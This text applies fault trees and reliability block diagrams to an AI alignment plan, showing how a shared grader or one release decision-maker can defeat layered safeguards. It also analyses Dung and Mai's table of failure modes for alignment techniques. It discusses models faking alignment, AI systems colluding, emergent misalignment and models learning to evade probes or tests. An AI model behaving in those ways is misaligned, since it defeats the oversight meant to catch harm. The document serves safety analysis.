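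The diagram saves work because different paths can share the same later questions. How much it saves depends on the order of the questions, and finding the best order is still a research problem. Basgöze and colleagues tested their software on 215 trees, the largest with 1,567 basic events.

Sinnamon (1996), in *Binary Decision Diagrams for Fault Tree Analysis*, thought the older expansion methods had little room left to improve computationally. But in 2003 Rauzy reported improvements that made MOCUS, one of those methods, very efficient. *Fast-MCS* (2026) presents a newer tool that starts from the minimal path sets and finds the cut sets by repeatedly splitting the path sets into those that contain a given event and those that don't.

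Another approach is to run a satisfiability solver on the tree. This is a program that looks for true and false values that make a logical formula true. In *Identifying Maximum Probability Minimal Cut Sets with MaxSAT*, Barrère and Hankin (2020) give less likely events larger penalties, and the solver finds the cut set with the lowest total penalty. They report that this method handles trees with thousands of nodes in seconds. With equal penalties, it would find the smallest cut set.

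A larger cut set can be more likely than a smaller one. In Barrère and Hankin's example, a fire protection system has two single points of failure, an empty water supply and blocked nozzles, with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002. The most likely cut set is the failure of both fire sensors, with a probability of 0.02. An analyst should therefore use the size of a set as a guide to where the plan's structure is weak, and estimate the risk separately.

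### One grader behind several safeguards

The thruster had no single point of failure, but Stamatelatos and colleagues then ask what would happen if its isolation valves all had the same manufacturing flaw. The thruster could keep firing even if the timer and the emergency switch both worked. To account for this, they add an event F for the shared flaw to both branches that meet at the top AND gate. Since F·F = F, the flaw forms a cut set by itself.

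The example plan could have a similar weakness. Suppose the company uses one AI model, the grader, to score answers during training, mark the behavioural tests and monitor the released model. Let G be the event that the grader rates the harmful behaviour as acceptable. If G occurs, training rewards the behaviour, the tests miss it and the monitor doesn't flag it.

The analyst adds G as an alternative cause of each failure it can produce, so A becomes A + G, B becomes B + G and M becomes M + G. The letters A, B and M now stand for failures with causes other than the grader. The interpretability audit does not use the grader, so the term I does not change.

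```
Top = (A + G)·(B + G)·I·(M + G + H)

(A + G)·(B + G) = A·B + A·G + G·B + G·G      multiply out
                = A·B + A·G + G·B + G        delete the repeat
                = A·B + G                    absorb A·G and G·B

(A·B + G)·(M + G + H)
                = A·B·M + A·B·G + A·B·H + G·M + G·G + G·H
                = A·B·M + A·B·G + A·B·H + G·M + G + G·H
                = A·B·M + A·B·H + G

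Top = A·B·I·M + A·B·I·H + G·I
```

The minimal cut sets are now {G, I}, {A, B, I, M} and {A, B, I, H}. The smallest has two members instead of four, although the company's list of safeguards hasn't changed. The halt does not depend on the grader, but it doesn't help against {G, I} because operators who hear no alarm have no reason to trigger it.

This result depends on using the same letter for the grader in all three places. If three teams each drew part of the tree and called the grader's failure G1, G2 and G3, the expansion would give 12 minimal cut sets of four events each, hiding the weakness. Stamatelatos and colleagues have a rule to prevent this for human errors. The analyst gives an error that can disable several components a single identifier and repeats it wherever the error appears.

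The tree also assumes, debatably, that a blind grader is sure to leave the model with harmful aims. The grader may only fail to correct such aims, which the model acquires for some other reason or not at all. In that case A stays as it was, the expression becomes A·(B + G)·I·(M + G + H), and the first set is {A, G, I} instead of {G, I}. An analyst who can't tell which version is right should keep both. Experiments are needed to find out how often real safeguards share a blind spot, since the algebra only shows what follows if they do.

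Now suppose the audit relies on the grader too, for instance because the auditors use it to decide which of the model's internal states look suspicious. I becomes I + G. Multiplying this by the other brackets gives

```
Top = (A·B·M + A·B·H + G)·(I + G)
    = A·B·I·M + A·B·M·G + A·B·I·H + A·B·H·G + G·I + G·G
    = A·B·I·M + A·B·I·H + G
```

The grader is now a single point of failure. All the products that contain G and something else disappear, because G is enough.

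The analyst finds the path sets of this version by negating the expression. Negation swaps AND with OR and replaces each event with its non-occurrence, marked with a prime.

```
Top' = G'·(A·B·I·M)'·(A·B·I·H)'
     = G'·(A' + B' + I' + M')·(A' + B' + I' + H')
     = G'·(A' + B' + I' + M'·H')
     = G'·A' + G'·B' + G'·I' + G'·M'·H'
```

The third line uses the rule (X + Y)·(X + Z) = X + Y·Z, which does not hold in ordinary arithmetic. The minimal path sets are {A, G}, {B, G}, {G, I} and {G, H, M}. Before the tree included the grader, they were {A}, {B}, {I} and {H, M}, so good training, good tests or a good audit would have been enough alone. Now every path set includes G, so the company cannot rely on any safeguard without also showing that the grader recognizes the harmful behaviour.

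The other solution is to make some safeguards independent of the grader. Stamatelatos and colleagues took a similar approach with a container for bringing samples back to Earth. One rubber seal was not reliable enough, and a single cause such as cold could make three identical ones fail together. They therefore put a metal seal between two rubber ones, set the rubber seals in different planes and added a fused plug. Dust could still get past everything except the last seal.

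In the example plan, using an audit that doesn't rely on the grader enlarges the smallest cut set from {G} to {G, I}. If the tests don't rely on the grader either, the smallest cut set becomes {B, G, I}. A fifth safeguard that relied on the same grader would provide no extra protection against G.

### Findings that nobody has to act on

We now set the grader aside and add an event that the original drawing omitted, in which the company releases the model despite a warning from the checks. This event was labeled R, but from here on we call it D, for decision. D defeats B's safeguard and I's, so we add it beside both B and I.

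```
Top = A·(B + D)·(I + D)·(M + H)
    = A·(B·I + B·D + D·I + D·D)·(M + H)
    = A·(B·I + D)·(M + H)
    = A·B·I·M + A·B·I·H + A·D·M + A·D·H
```

Two new minimal cut sets appear, {A, D, M} and {A, D, H}. Neither contains B or I, so perfect tests and a perfect audit would eliminate the two sets of four but leave these two.

A test, like the coding assistant's alarm, is therefore only part of a safeguard, because its warning has no effect unless somebody is required to respond. If a safety document describes the tests in detail but doesn't say who must stop the release when they fail, an analyst has no grounds for leaving D out.

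The usual fault tree conventions would make it easy to leave out a decision to release despite bad findings. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that analysts generally don't model people taking inappropriate actions, as opposed to failing to take the right ones, because there is no clear limit to what people might do. That reasoning is weaker here because the release is one identifiable decision, and an analyst can look up who makes it and whether they have overruled bad findings before.

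The same people may also control the halt. If the manager who dismissed the audit would dismiss an alarm for the same reasons, D belongs beside H as well:

```
Top = A·(B·I + D)·(M + H + D)
    = A·B·I·M + A·B·I·H + A·D
```

Bad training and one stubborn manager are now enough to defeat the plan. Requiring a second person's consent to release would help, because {A, D} would then require two bad decisions instead of one. It would help much less if the second person worked for the first.

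Adding D and G to the tree separately misses the cut set {D, G}. With both in the tree, and an audit that doesn't use the grader, the minimal cut sets are {G, I}, {D, G}, {A, D, M}, {A, D, H}, {A, B, I, M} and {A, B, I, H}. In the {D, G} case, the blind grader defeats training, the tests and monitoring, and the company releases the model even though the audit finds the harmful aims. The analyst should therefore add every known shared event before expanding the tree.

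### Where to look for shared events

Stamatelatos and colleagues list four typical ways for one cause to disable several parts: a flaw in a common design or material, an installation error, a maintenance error and a harsh environment. In one of their examples, workers installed several valves backwards, and nobody noticed because nobody tested them afterwards. The equivalents in an alignment plan are less familiar, so a list helps.

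| What safeguards may share | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Did the developers build several safeguards from the same examples? | Training, tests and monitor all cover the same kinds of harm and miss the same others |
| Graders | Who or what decides that behaviour is harmful at each stage? | Event G |
| Base models | Are the monitor, the grader and the released model versions of one model? | The monitor finds the same bad argument convincing as the model it watches |
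| Staff | Do the same people run more than one safeguard? | One team writes the tests and chooses what the monitor looks for |
| Suppliers | Does an outside company provide parts of several safeguards? | A fault in a contractor's software hides results from both the tests and the audit |
| Decision rights | Who can overrule each safeguard? | Event D |
| Assumptions | What has to be true of the model for each safeguard to work? | The tests and the monitor both assume that the model cannot tell when it is under observation |

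The analyst should start with events under the same AND gate, where a shared cause does the most damage. A cause shared by M and H matters less, since either one already defeats the pair. The analyst can take each minimal cut set and check its events in pairs. {A, B, I, M} has six pairs, and seven questions for each pair makes 42, which a small group could answer in an afternoon. Each "yes" becomes a new event with its own letter, and the analyst expands the tree again. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise including a common cause when in doubt and checking later how much it changes the result.

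Software can do part of this checking. The logic that Nicoletti and colleagues propose includes a query for whether two parts of a tree depend on a common basic event. But the tree as first drawn doesn't include the grader, so the query would show the tests and the monitoring to be independent even if the company used one grader for both. The expansion has the same limit, because it finds every minimal cut set that follows from the events the analyst has named and none that involve anything else. If the smallest set has four members, the plan may have four layers of protection, or the analyst may have missed a shared dependency such as the grader.

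## Checking whether alignment techniques fail under the same conditions

An analyst can find a shared grader by asking the company which models it uses for grading. Other dependencies come from how the techniques work. For example, two training techniques with separate data and graders could still both fail because the model has learned to fake good behaviour.

Developers increasingly rely on combining safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection, as a core principle of risk management. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026; first preprint October 2025) examines how much protection such layers provide if they share weaknesses. It compares seven alignment techniques under seven conditions that could make them fail.

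If ten alignment techniques each fail with probability 0.1, the probability that they all fail together depends on how correlated their failures are. It is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, if the failures are independent, and 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated. A single technique that fails with probability 0.01 is 100 million times as likely to fail as all ten together in the first case, but only a tenth as likely in the second.

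### The seven techniques

| Technique | How it works |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | People rate the model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI does the rating, following principles that people wrote |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, which may end up performing better than the supervisor |
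| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, a person picks the winner, and training rewards it |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find the internal activity that goes with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress it |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, and developers train those AIs to match the combined result, then repeat the process |

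All seven techniques try to make the AI itself safe through its training or design. Dung and Mai leave out tests, monitoring and governance, though they consider these promising additional layers. So in the example plan, the techniques would mostly affect event A, in which training leaves the model with harmful aims.

### How Dung and Mai judged each technique

Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to keep the AI safe. They look for general conditions that might affect many techniques, and leave out those specific to one technique, such as debaters in AI debate being able to persuade people of falsehoods as easily as truths.

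In the first condition (COST), developers are unwilling or unable to give up what safety requires, which is often some performance. RLHF avoids this failure because companies want it anyway to make models more helpful. RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering require few extra resources when added to existing methods. But a Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than its competitors for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to divide up every task. It is unclear whether debate would fail, since it is expensive with human judges but might become affordable if AIs did most of the judging.

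AI capabilities might also become extreme or improve in sudden jumps (CAP). People can't give accurate feedback on work far beyond their own skills, which undermines RLHF. Debate has a similar problem, because people may be no better at judging superintelligent AIs' debates than gorillas would be at judging human ones. RLAIF and weak-to-strong training could fail if a jump leaves today's models too weak to supervise their successors. Representation engineering avoids this problem because it acts on the internal causes of behaviour, and iterated amplification avoids it because the person dividing up the tasks controls which skills the AI learns. A Scientist AI might develop goals of its own once it is capable enough, so the table marks it as unclear.

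The third condition is a strong tendency, early in training, for models to pretend to be aligned (DEC). This deception could make RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training fail. It could also defeat representation engineering, which developers apply only after the model has acquired its abilities. Dung and Mai count debate as safe because a successful debate would expose the deception. They rely on formal results in which honest strategies win, but those results depend on idealized assumptions. They also count a Scientist AI as safe, because deception requires goals and a Scientist AI would have none.

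If AI systems collude (COLL), they can defeat techniques in which one AI trains or checks another. This affects RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and debate, but not RLHF or representation engineering. Collusion could also affect a Scientist AI that guards another system, though Dung and Mai leave that question open.

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more broadly. Researchers have shown this in models trained with RLHF, and Dung and Mai argue by analogy that it would also occur with RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and debate. Representation engineering might suppress the internal patterns behind emergent misalignment. Dung and Mai think Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid the problem by not using the usual pretraining on large amounts of text.

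Another condition (EVAL) is that evaluating a task is not much easier than doing it. This threatens RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and debate because all four depend on judging outputs.

Finally, models might generalize from alignment training in dangerous ways (GEN), for example by behaving well in training and badly in new situations. Only Scientist AI avoids this failure, because it does not rely on alignment training. Training with representation engineering might teach a model to deceive more effectively rather than to stop deceiving.

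In the full table, "yes" means that the condition threatens the technique.

| Technique | COST | CAP | DEC | COLL | EM | EVAL | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
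| Scientist AI | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Most of these entries rest on arguments rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory and uncertain. They conclude that relying on RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training is risky because the three share so many failure modes. They recommend public funding for Scientist AI and iterated amplification, since private developers are unlikely to accept the cost. They also want more research on combining debate with representation engineering, and on how models generalize from alignment training. They argue that adding a technique with unusual weaknesses can improve a combination more than adding a more reliable one with the usual weaknesses.

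### From the table to a fault tree

The cut sets below are calculated from Dung and Mai's table, since they do not draw a fault tree themselves. The calculation assumes that a technique fails if any condition marked "yes" holds (an OR gate). The whole combination fails only if every technique in it fails (an AND gate). At first, unclear entries count as safe.

RLHF fails under five conditions: CAP, DEC, EM, EVAL and GEN. RLAIF and weak-to-strong training also fail under all five, so each condition is a single point of failure for the three techniques together. COLL is not a single point of failure, because RLHF does not fail under it. By this count, a developer who already uses RLHF gains nothing by adding the other two techniques.

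Debate and representation engineering have less in common. Expanding the tree in the same way as for the example plan gives

```
Both fail = (CAP + COLL + EM + EVAL + GEN)·(DEC + GEN)
          = GEN + DEC·CAP + DEC·COLL + DEC·EM + DEC·EVAL
```

GEN is the only single point of failure. Each of the other four minimal cut sets pairs early deception with a condition that defeats debate.

A Scientist AI fails only under COST, so including one adds COST to all five sets. The single point of failure GEN becomes the pair {GEN, COST}, and the four pairs become sets of three. Adding the remaining four techniques doesn't change these sets. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training fail under either DEC or GEN, and every set already contains at least one of those. Iterated amplification fails under COST, which is now in every set.

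The next table also shows what happens if the unclear entries count as failures instead.

| Combination | Unclear entries count as safe | Unclear entries count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training | {CAP}, {DEC}, {EM}, {EVAL}, {GEN} | The same |
| Debate, representation engineering | {GEN}, {DEC, CAP}, {DEC, COLL}, {DEC, EM}, {DEC, EVAL} | The same, plus {DEC, COST} |
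| Those two and Scientist AI | {GEN, COST}, {DEC, CAP, COST}, {DEC, COLL, COST}, {DEC, EM, COST}, {DEC, EVAL, COST} | {GEN, COST}, {GEN, CAP}, {GEN, COLL}, {DEC, COST}, {DEC, CAP}, {DEC, COLL} |
| All seven | The same as for those three | {GEN, COST}, {GEN, CAP}, {GEN, COLL}, {DEC, COST} |

Scientist AI still removes the single point of failure when the unclear entries count against it, but the combination of three now fails under any of six pairs of conditions, instead of one pair and four sets of three. Iterated amplification also becomes useful because it survives {DEC, CAP} and {DEC, COLL}, so neither pair makes all seven techniques fail.

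The tree also qualifies one of the recommendations. Scientist AI and iterated amplification each look promising because few conditions threaten them, but both fail under COST, the condition that developers refuse to pay for them. A plan that relied only on these two would therefore have a single point of failure.

Some of the conditions can also defeat safeguards outside the table. Suppose the company in the example plan trains its model with RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training. By the table, DEC is enough to cause A. A model that pretends to be aligned may also behave well in the tests, which causes B. If the analyst adds DEC as another cause of both events, the plan has two new minimal cut sets, {DEC, I, M} and {DEC, I, H}, so three failures are enough to defeat it instead of four.

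### Where the table and the text disagree

The table marks iterated amplification as safe from early deception and collusion, but the text says that AIs working on different subtasks may be prone to both. The paper's closing discussion also lists debate and Scientist AI as the only techniques that early deception does not threaten. If the text is right, adding iterated amplification to any combination that includes representation engineering would not help, because DEC and GEN, the only conditions that defeat representation engineering, would also defeat iterated amplification. The two pairs that iterated amplification removed above would then return.

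The table and the detailed assessment both list GEN as a failure mode of representation engineering, but the discussion describes the technique as prone to DEC and not to the conditions that threaten debate, which include GEN. If the discussion is right, debate and representation engineering have no single point of failure, but five pairs of conditions would defeat both, and each pair includes DEC. The table is more credible here because the detailed assessment gives a reason for listing GEN.

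A third disagreement concerns Scientist AI under CAP, which is listed as unclear in the table but as a failure mode in the text. Following the text adds {GEN, CAP} and {DEC, CAP} to the minimal cut sets of the combination of three, and paying for safety would not prevent either. An analyst who uses the table should therefore record which version of each disputed entry they put in the tree.

### What the cut sets can't show

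The calculation treats each "yes" as certain failure, but Dung and Mai mean only a non-negligible chance. If GEN holds, and debate and representation engineering then each have an independent one in ten chance of failing, both fail one time in 100, yet the tree shows GEN as sufficient for both to fail. A more accurate tree would put GEN under an AND gate with a separate event for each technique, such as "debate fails, given GEN". The single point of failure would then become a set of three events that must all occur. The table also can't show that RLAIF adds nothing to RLHF in practice, since RLAIF might catch some of the cases that RLHF misses even when a shared condition holds.

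COST differs from the other six events because if nobody pays for a Scientist AI, the technique is absent rather than failing, and the plan relies on whatever remains. Two trees would be clearer, one for a plan that includes the technique and one for a plan that does not. The first tree would omit COST, because developers have paid for the technique. If the unclear entries count as safe, this tree would have no cut sets, which would mean that a Scientist AI never fails, a claim Dung and Mai do not make. If the unclear entries count as failures, four pairs remain: {GEN, CAP}, {GEN, COLL}, {DEC, CAP} and {DEC, COLL}.

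The AND gate also assumes that developers can use all the techniques at once. According to Dung and Mai, RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering combine fairly easily, because developers can apply them to a model that has already learned most of its abilities. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns abilities and alignment together, and Scientist AI needs a new kind of system. Scientist AI could still separately guard a conventional model, but collusion between the two would then be a concern.

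Broad failure conditions can make techniques look more alike than they are. Debate fails under GEN if a model that learned honesty in debates is dishonest elsewhere, while representation engineering fails under GEN if the model learns to hide its deception. These may be separate events, in which case no single event defeats both techniques, though any of ten pairs of events would. Treating the two events as one would then suggest a shared weakness that doesn't exist. The opposite error occurred when three teams hid a shared weakness by giving the same grader three different names.

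### Experiments on shared failures

The following experiments test some of the assumptions behind the table, but none of them combines two of the seven techniques and counts how often both fail.

Several studies concern AI judges, which RLAIF depends on and which debate might use to reduce its cost. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families questions that 100 people had already answered, and treated the people's majority answer as correct. On one set of 1,000 questions, the models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Kohli estimates that the nine judges provide about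 as much information as two independent ones.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the style of prompt or the training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. The problem may get worse, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

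These judges made the same mistakes separately, without colluding, and the table has no column for that kind of failure. An analyst could add one for blind spots shared by the AI that gives feedback and the AI in training, which are similar to the grader's failure in the example plan. Such blind spots would threaten RLAIF, and also debate if an AI picks the winner.

Adding a different kind of check may help more than adding another AI judge. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that a second AI judge added little to the first, while a set of fixed rules failed almost independently of a judge. These tests did not include an attacker who adapted to the checks. Such an attacker, or a capable model with harmful aims, could look for actions that get past both the rules and the judge, so their failures might not stay independent.

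Evidence on emergent misalignment suggests that different remedies can fail under the same conditions. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three remedies: mixing harmless examples into the bad training data, training on harmless examples afterwards, and adding instructions during training that present the bad behaviour as acceptable. All three reduced or eliminated misbehaviour on standard tests, but it returned in each case when the prompts resembled the bad training data.

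In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% insecure code. Under standard test conditions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, but when they told it to format its answers as code, the rate was 22.3%. The remedies often lowered the rate even with such cues. The experiments were small and artificial, but they show how one condition can defeat both training and testing. The remedy leaves the misbehaviour in place, and the tests miss it because they don't include the cue.

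Representation engineering may do better under GEN than the table suggests. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training models with probes, small classifiers that detect a property such as dishonesty in a model's internal activity. When the probe stayed fixed, the model soon learned to evade it and kept behaving badly, much as Dung and Mai feared. When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, the models became less harmful or more honest, and a newly trained probe could still detect the property.

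The experiments covered two kinds of behaviour in three fairly small models, and the models may not have learned quite what the researchers intended. They often reinterpreted harmful requests instead of refusing them. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Still, the results are a reason to change the technique's entry under GEN from "yes" to "unclear". That entry determines whether debate and representation engineering have a single point of failure, so an analyst should continue the analysis with both versions.

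## Drawing the plan as a reliability block diagram

A reliability block diagram shows the routes by which a plan can succeed, so a reader can see whether they all run through one part, such as the shared grader.

### Formulas for independent parts

Let R be the probability that a part works. If the parts fail independently, the following formulas give the probability that a group of n parts works.

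| Arrangement | The group works if | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Series | every part works | R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ |
| Parallel | at least one part works | 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)…(1 − Rₙ) |
| k-out-of-n, identical parts | at least k parts work | the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × Rⁱ × (1 − R)ⁿ⁻ⁱ |

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i parts out of n. If the parts of a k-out-of-n group differ, the analyst adds up the probabilities of all the combinations in which at least k work.

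Engineers call the series formula Lusser's law. According to Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, the first ten German V-1 missiles all exploded on the launch pad or came down too early, although their builders had tried to use high-quality parts. The builders consulted Robert Lusser, who worked out that the reliabilities of parts in series multiply. If a system needs 100 parts and each works 99% of the time, the system works only 37% of the time.

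Repeated use has the same effect. In the NASA guide *Binomial Distribution And The “k-out-of-n” Case*, Adams considers a vehicle that fails on one mission in 400, which gives it a 78% chance of completing 100 missions. A company that reuses one alignment plan for every new model also needs the plan to work every time, but a flaw in the plan itself would recur in each model instead of occurring at random.

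Adams also compares k = 1, 2 and 3 for a group of three parts that each work with probability 0.9. The group works with probability 0.999 if it needs one part, 0.972 if it needs two and 0.729 if it needs all three. The first figure matches the parallel formula, the second is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³, and the third matches the series formula.

For a larger diagram, the analyst works from the inside out and replaces each group of blocks with a single block. In another of Adams's examples, a spacecraft needs two of its four gyros, and each gyro needs one of its two sensors. A sensor works with probability 0.5255, so a gyro works with probability 0.775, and at least two of the four gyros work with probability 0.962.

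A plan's reliability also depends on how its duplicate parts are grouped. *Formal Dependability Modeling and Analysis* (Ahmed, Hasan and Tahar, 2016) gives formulas for parallel chains and for chains of parallel groups. Suppose a company has two monitors and two ways to halt its model, and each of these four parts works independently with probability 0.9. If each monitor can trigger only its own halt, the system fails with probability (1 − 0.9²)² = 0.036. If either monitor can trigger either halt, the same four parts fail with probability 1 − (1 − 0.1²)² = 0.020, a little over half the risk.

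### The example plan in blocks

In the diagrams below, each block has the letter of the event that would make it fail. Block A, for example, works if training leaves the model without harmful aims. As first drawn, the example plan looks like this:

```
         ┌── A ─────────┐
         ├── B ─────────┤
start ───┤              ├─── no serious harm
         ├── I ─────────┤
         └── M ──── H ──┘
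```

The four routes are the plan's minimal path sets, and each minimal cut set blocks all of them.

Suppose each block works with probability 0.9, an invented figure. The route through M and H then works with probability 0.81, and the whole plan fails with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.00019.

If training, tests, audit and monitoring all rely on the grader, the tree contains G in four places, and it takes several lines of algebra to show that G is a single point of failure. In the block diagram, G is in series before all the routes:

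```
               ┌── A ─────────┐
               ├── B ─────────┤
start ─── G ───┤              ├─── no serious harm
               ├── I ─────────┤
               └── M ──── H ──┘
```

As in the tree, A, B, I and M now cover only failures not caused by the grader. However good these safeguards are, the plan can't be more reliable than G. If G also works with probability 0.9, the plan fails with probability 0.10, over 500 times the earlier figure.

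An audit that doesn't use the grader has a route around it:

```
         ┌── I ───────────────────────┐
start ───┤                            ├─── no serious harm
         │         ┌── A ─────────┐   │
         └── G ────┼── B ─────────┼───┘
                   └── M ──── H ──┘
```

The plan now fails only if both the audit and the branch through G fail, which has a probability of 0.010. If the tests didn't use the grader either, B would move to a third branch, and the probability would fall to 0.0012.

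This makes the block diagram useful for deciding which safeguards to separate from the grader. The tree is better for finding out why a safeguard might fail. An analyst can add the causes of a late halt under event H, such as a broken stop command or hesitant operators, and these are easier to think of as failures than as parts that have to work.

### When the same block appears twice

An analyst could also have drawn four separate routes, each with its own G block, for the plan that relies entirely on the grader. The logic would be correct, but the routes would look independent. Anyone applying the formulas would then treat one grader as four independent ones and get a failure probability of 0.0019 instead of 0.10.

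In that case the analyst can avoid the repetition by moving G to the front, but this doesn't always work. Suppose the plan also includes D, a release despite a warning, which defeats both the tests and the audit. If the audit doesn't use the grader, the diagram is:

```
         ┌── I ──── D ────────────────┐
start ───┤                            ├─── no serious harm
         │         ┌── A ─────────┐   │
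         └── G ────┼── B ──── D ──┼───┘
                   └── M ──── H ──┘
```

A version with only one D block would need two G blocks, and no arrangement of series and parallel groups avoids both repetitions. To get the right probability, the analyst calculates the result once with D working and once with D failed, then averages the two, weighted by the probability of each case. If every block works with probability 0.9, the plan fails with probability 0.0209. Treating the two D blocks as independent gives 0.0196. This error is small, but the error with four G blocks was a factor of 54, and an analyst can't tell from the drawings which error is larger.

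The current international standard, IEC's *Reliability block diagrams* (2016), has a separate clause on common blocks. One of its examples shows the same system drawn first with an arrow that restricts the routes and then with repeated blocks. Repetition is less of a problem in fault trees, where readers are used to it. In the full COVID-19 tree by Nicoletti and colleagues, four basic events occur in several places. An analyst who has to repeat a block should mark the copies as the same block, or use a fault tree instead.

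### How many objections should block a release

Some safeguards need a k-out-of-n arrangement. Suppose three reviewers examine a model before release. Each misses a real problem with probability 0.1 and objects to a sound model with probability 0.05, and their errors are independent. The company has to decide how many objections will block the release.

| Objections required | Misses that defeat the reviews | Probability of releasing a flawed model | Probability of blocking a sound model |
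|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.001 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.028 | 0.00725 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.271 | 0.000125 |

If the company requires k objections from n reviewers, the reviews still work when n − k reviewers miss the problem, because the other k object, but they fail when n − k + 1 miss it. *Concepts and Requirements*, a summary of a safety systems textbook from the Norwegian university NTNU, states the same rule for sensors that vote on whether to shut down a plant. In the fault tree, the misses go under a gate that needs n − k + 1 of its n inputs. With three reviewers and two objections required, any two misses form a minimal cut set.

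It takes k false alarms to block a sound model. The reviews can therefore tolerate n − k misses and k − 1 false alarms, as Lundteigen and Rausand show for industrial shutdown systems in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*. These tolerances add up to n − 1, so changing k only trades one for the other. Adding a reviewer raises the total. With four reviewers and two objections required, the probability of releasing a flawed model falls from 0.028 to 0.0037, while the probability of blocking a sound one roughly doubles to 0.014.

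The best k depends on how common flawed models are and on what each mistake costs. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analyse this choice for committees that approve projects. They count approvals rather than objections, so a rule that one objection blocks a release corresponds to unanimous approval in their model. They combine the stakes into one number, which for model releases is

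β = (share of flawed models × loss from releasing one) / (share of sound models × loss from blocking one).

With three reviewers, requiring one objection instead of two lowers the probability of a miss by 0.027 and raises the probability of a false alarm by 0.135. The change is worthwhile if β is above 0.135/0.027, or about 5. By the same reasoning, requiring all three objections is best only if β is below 0.03. If one model in 100 is seriously flawed, one objection should be enough when releasing a flawed model is more than about 500 times as bad as blocking a sound one. When it is between about 3 and 500 times as bad, requiring two objections is best.

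For harm on the scale of the example plan's top event, the ratio could well be above 500, which favours letting one objection block the release. But this calculation treats the error rates as fixed, and false alarms can change how people respond. Lundteigen and Rausand warn that false alarms can reduce users' confidence in a safety system. If one model in 100 is flawed and one objection is enough, 93% of the models the reviewers block will be sound. Managers who notice this may start overruling the reviewers, which makes event D more likely. Requiring two objections lowers the 93% to 42%.

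False alarms can also be dangerous. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of an airbag that inflates while someone is driving, and suddenly halting a model that runs hospital systems might be similarly dangerous. Before release, the company can reduce the harm from false alarms by letting one objection trigger further investigation instead of a final refusal.

### Panels, evaluators and signatures

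A panel of AI graders that votes on each answer has a k-out-of-n structure, but the formula for independent parts can greatly overstate its reliability. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On one benchmark the three judges were right 92% of the time on average, but they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

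Errors were about as strongly correlated between leading models from different providers as between three of Google's Gemini models. Adding five weaker, openly available models to six leading ones raised the independent evidence from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the three judges from different companies.

Requiring unanimity doesn't solve the problem either. When all nine judges in Kohli's main experiment agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but independent judges with similar error rates would have been right 99.99% of the time. An analyst can still use a k-out-of-n gate for such a panel, but should measure how often its members fail together.

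Outside evaluators may look like a panel even when they check for different things. Suppose one tests for hacking skills, another for deception, and a third for help with weapons. If only one of them can detect a given flaw and two objections are required, its warning counts only if another evaluator raises a false alarm. With the error rates above, a flawed model would get through 91% of the time, instead of the 2.8% in the table. In this case one objection has to be enough, and even then the reviews miss 9% of flawed models.

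Approval by several parties has the k-out-of-n form if each party makes its own judgment and nobody can bypass the count. Sah and Stiglitz also describe an arrangement in which one approval is enough, which they call a polyarchy. A company that can take its model from one evaluator to the next until one approves it has set up a polyarchy, even if its safety document describes the process differently. With three evaluators, the probability that a flawed model gets through is 0.271, because only one of them has to miss the problem.

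Requiring two people to sign makes a wrong release less likely but a missed halt more likely. If each person independently makes the wrong decision with probability 0.1, requiring both signatures lowers the chance of a wrong release to 0.01. The same rule for halts raises the chance of missing a necessary halt to 0.19, since either person can block it by not signing. If missed problems are the main concern, the company should require both signatures for a release and only one for a halt.

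### What static blocks leave out

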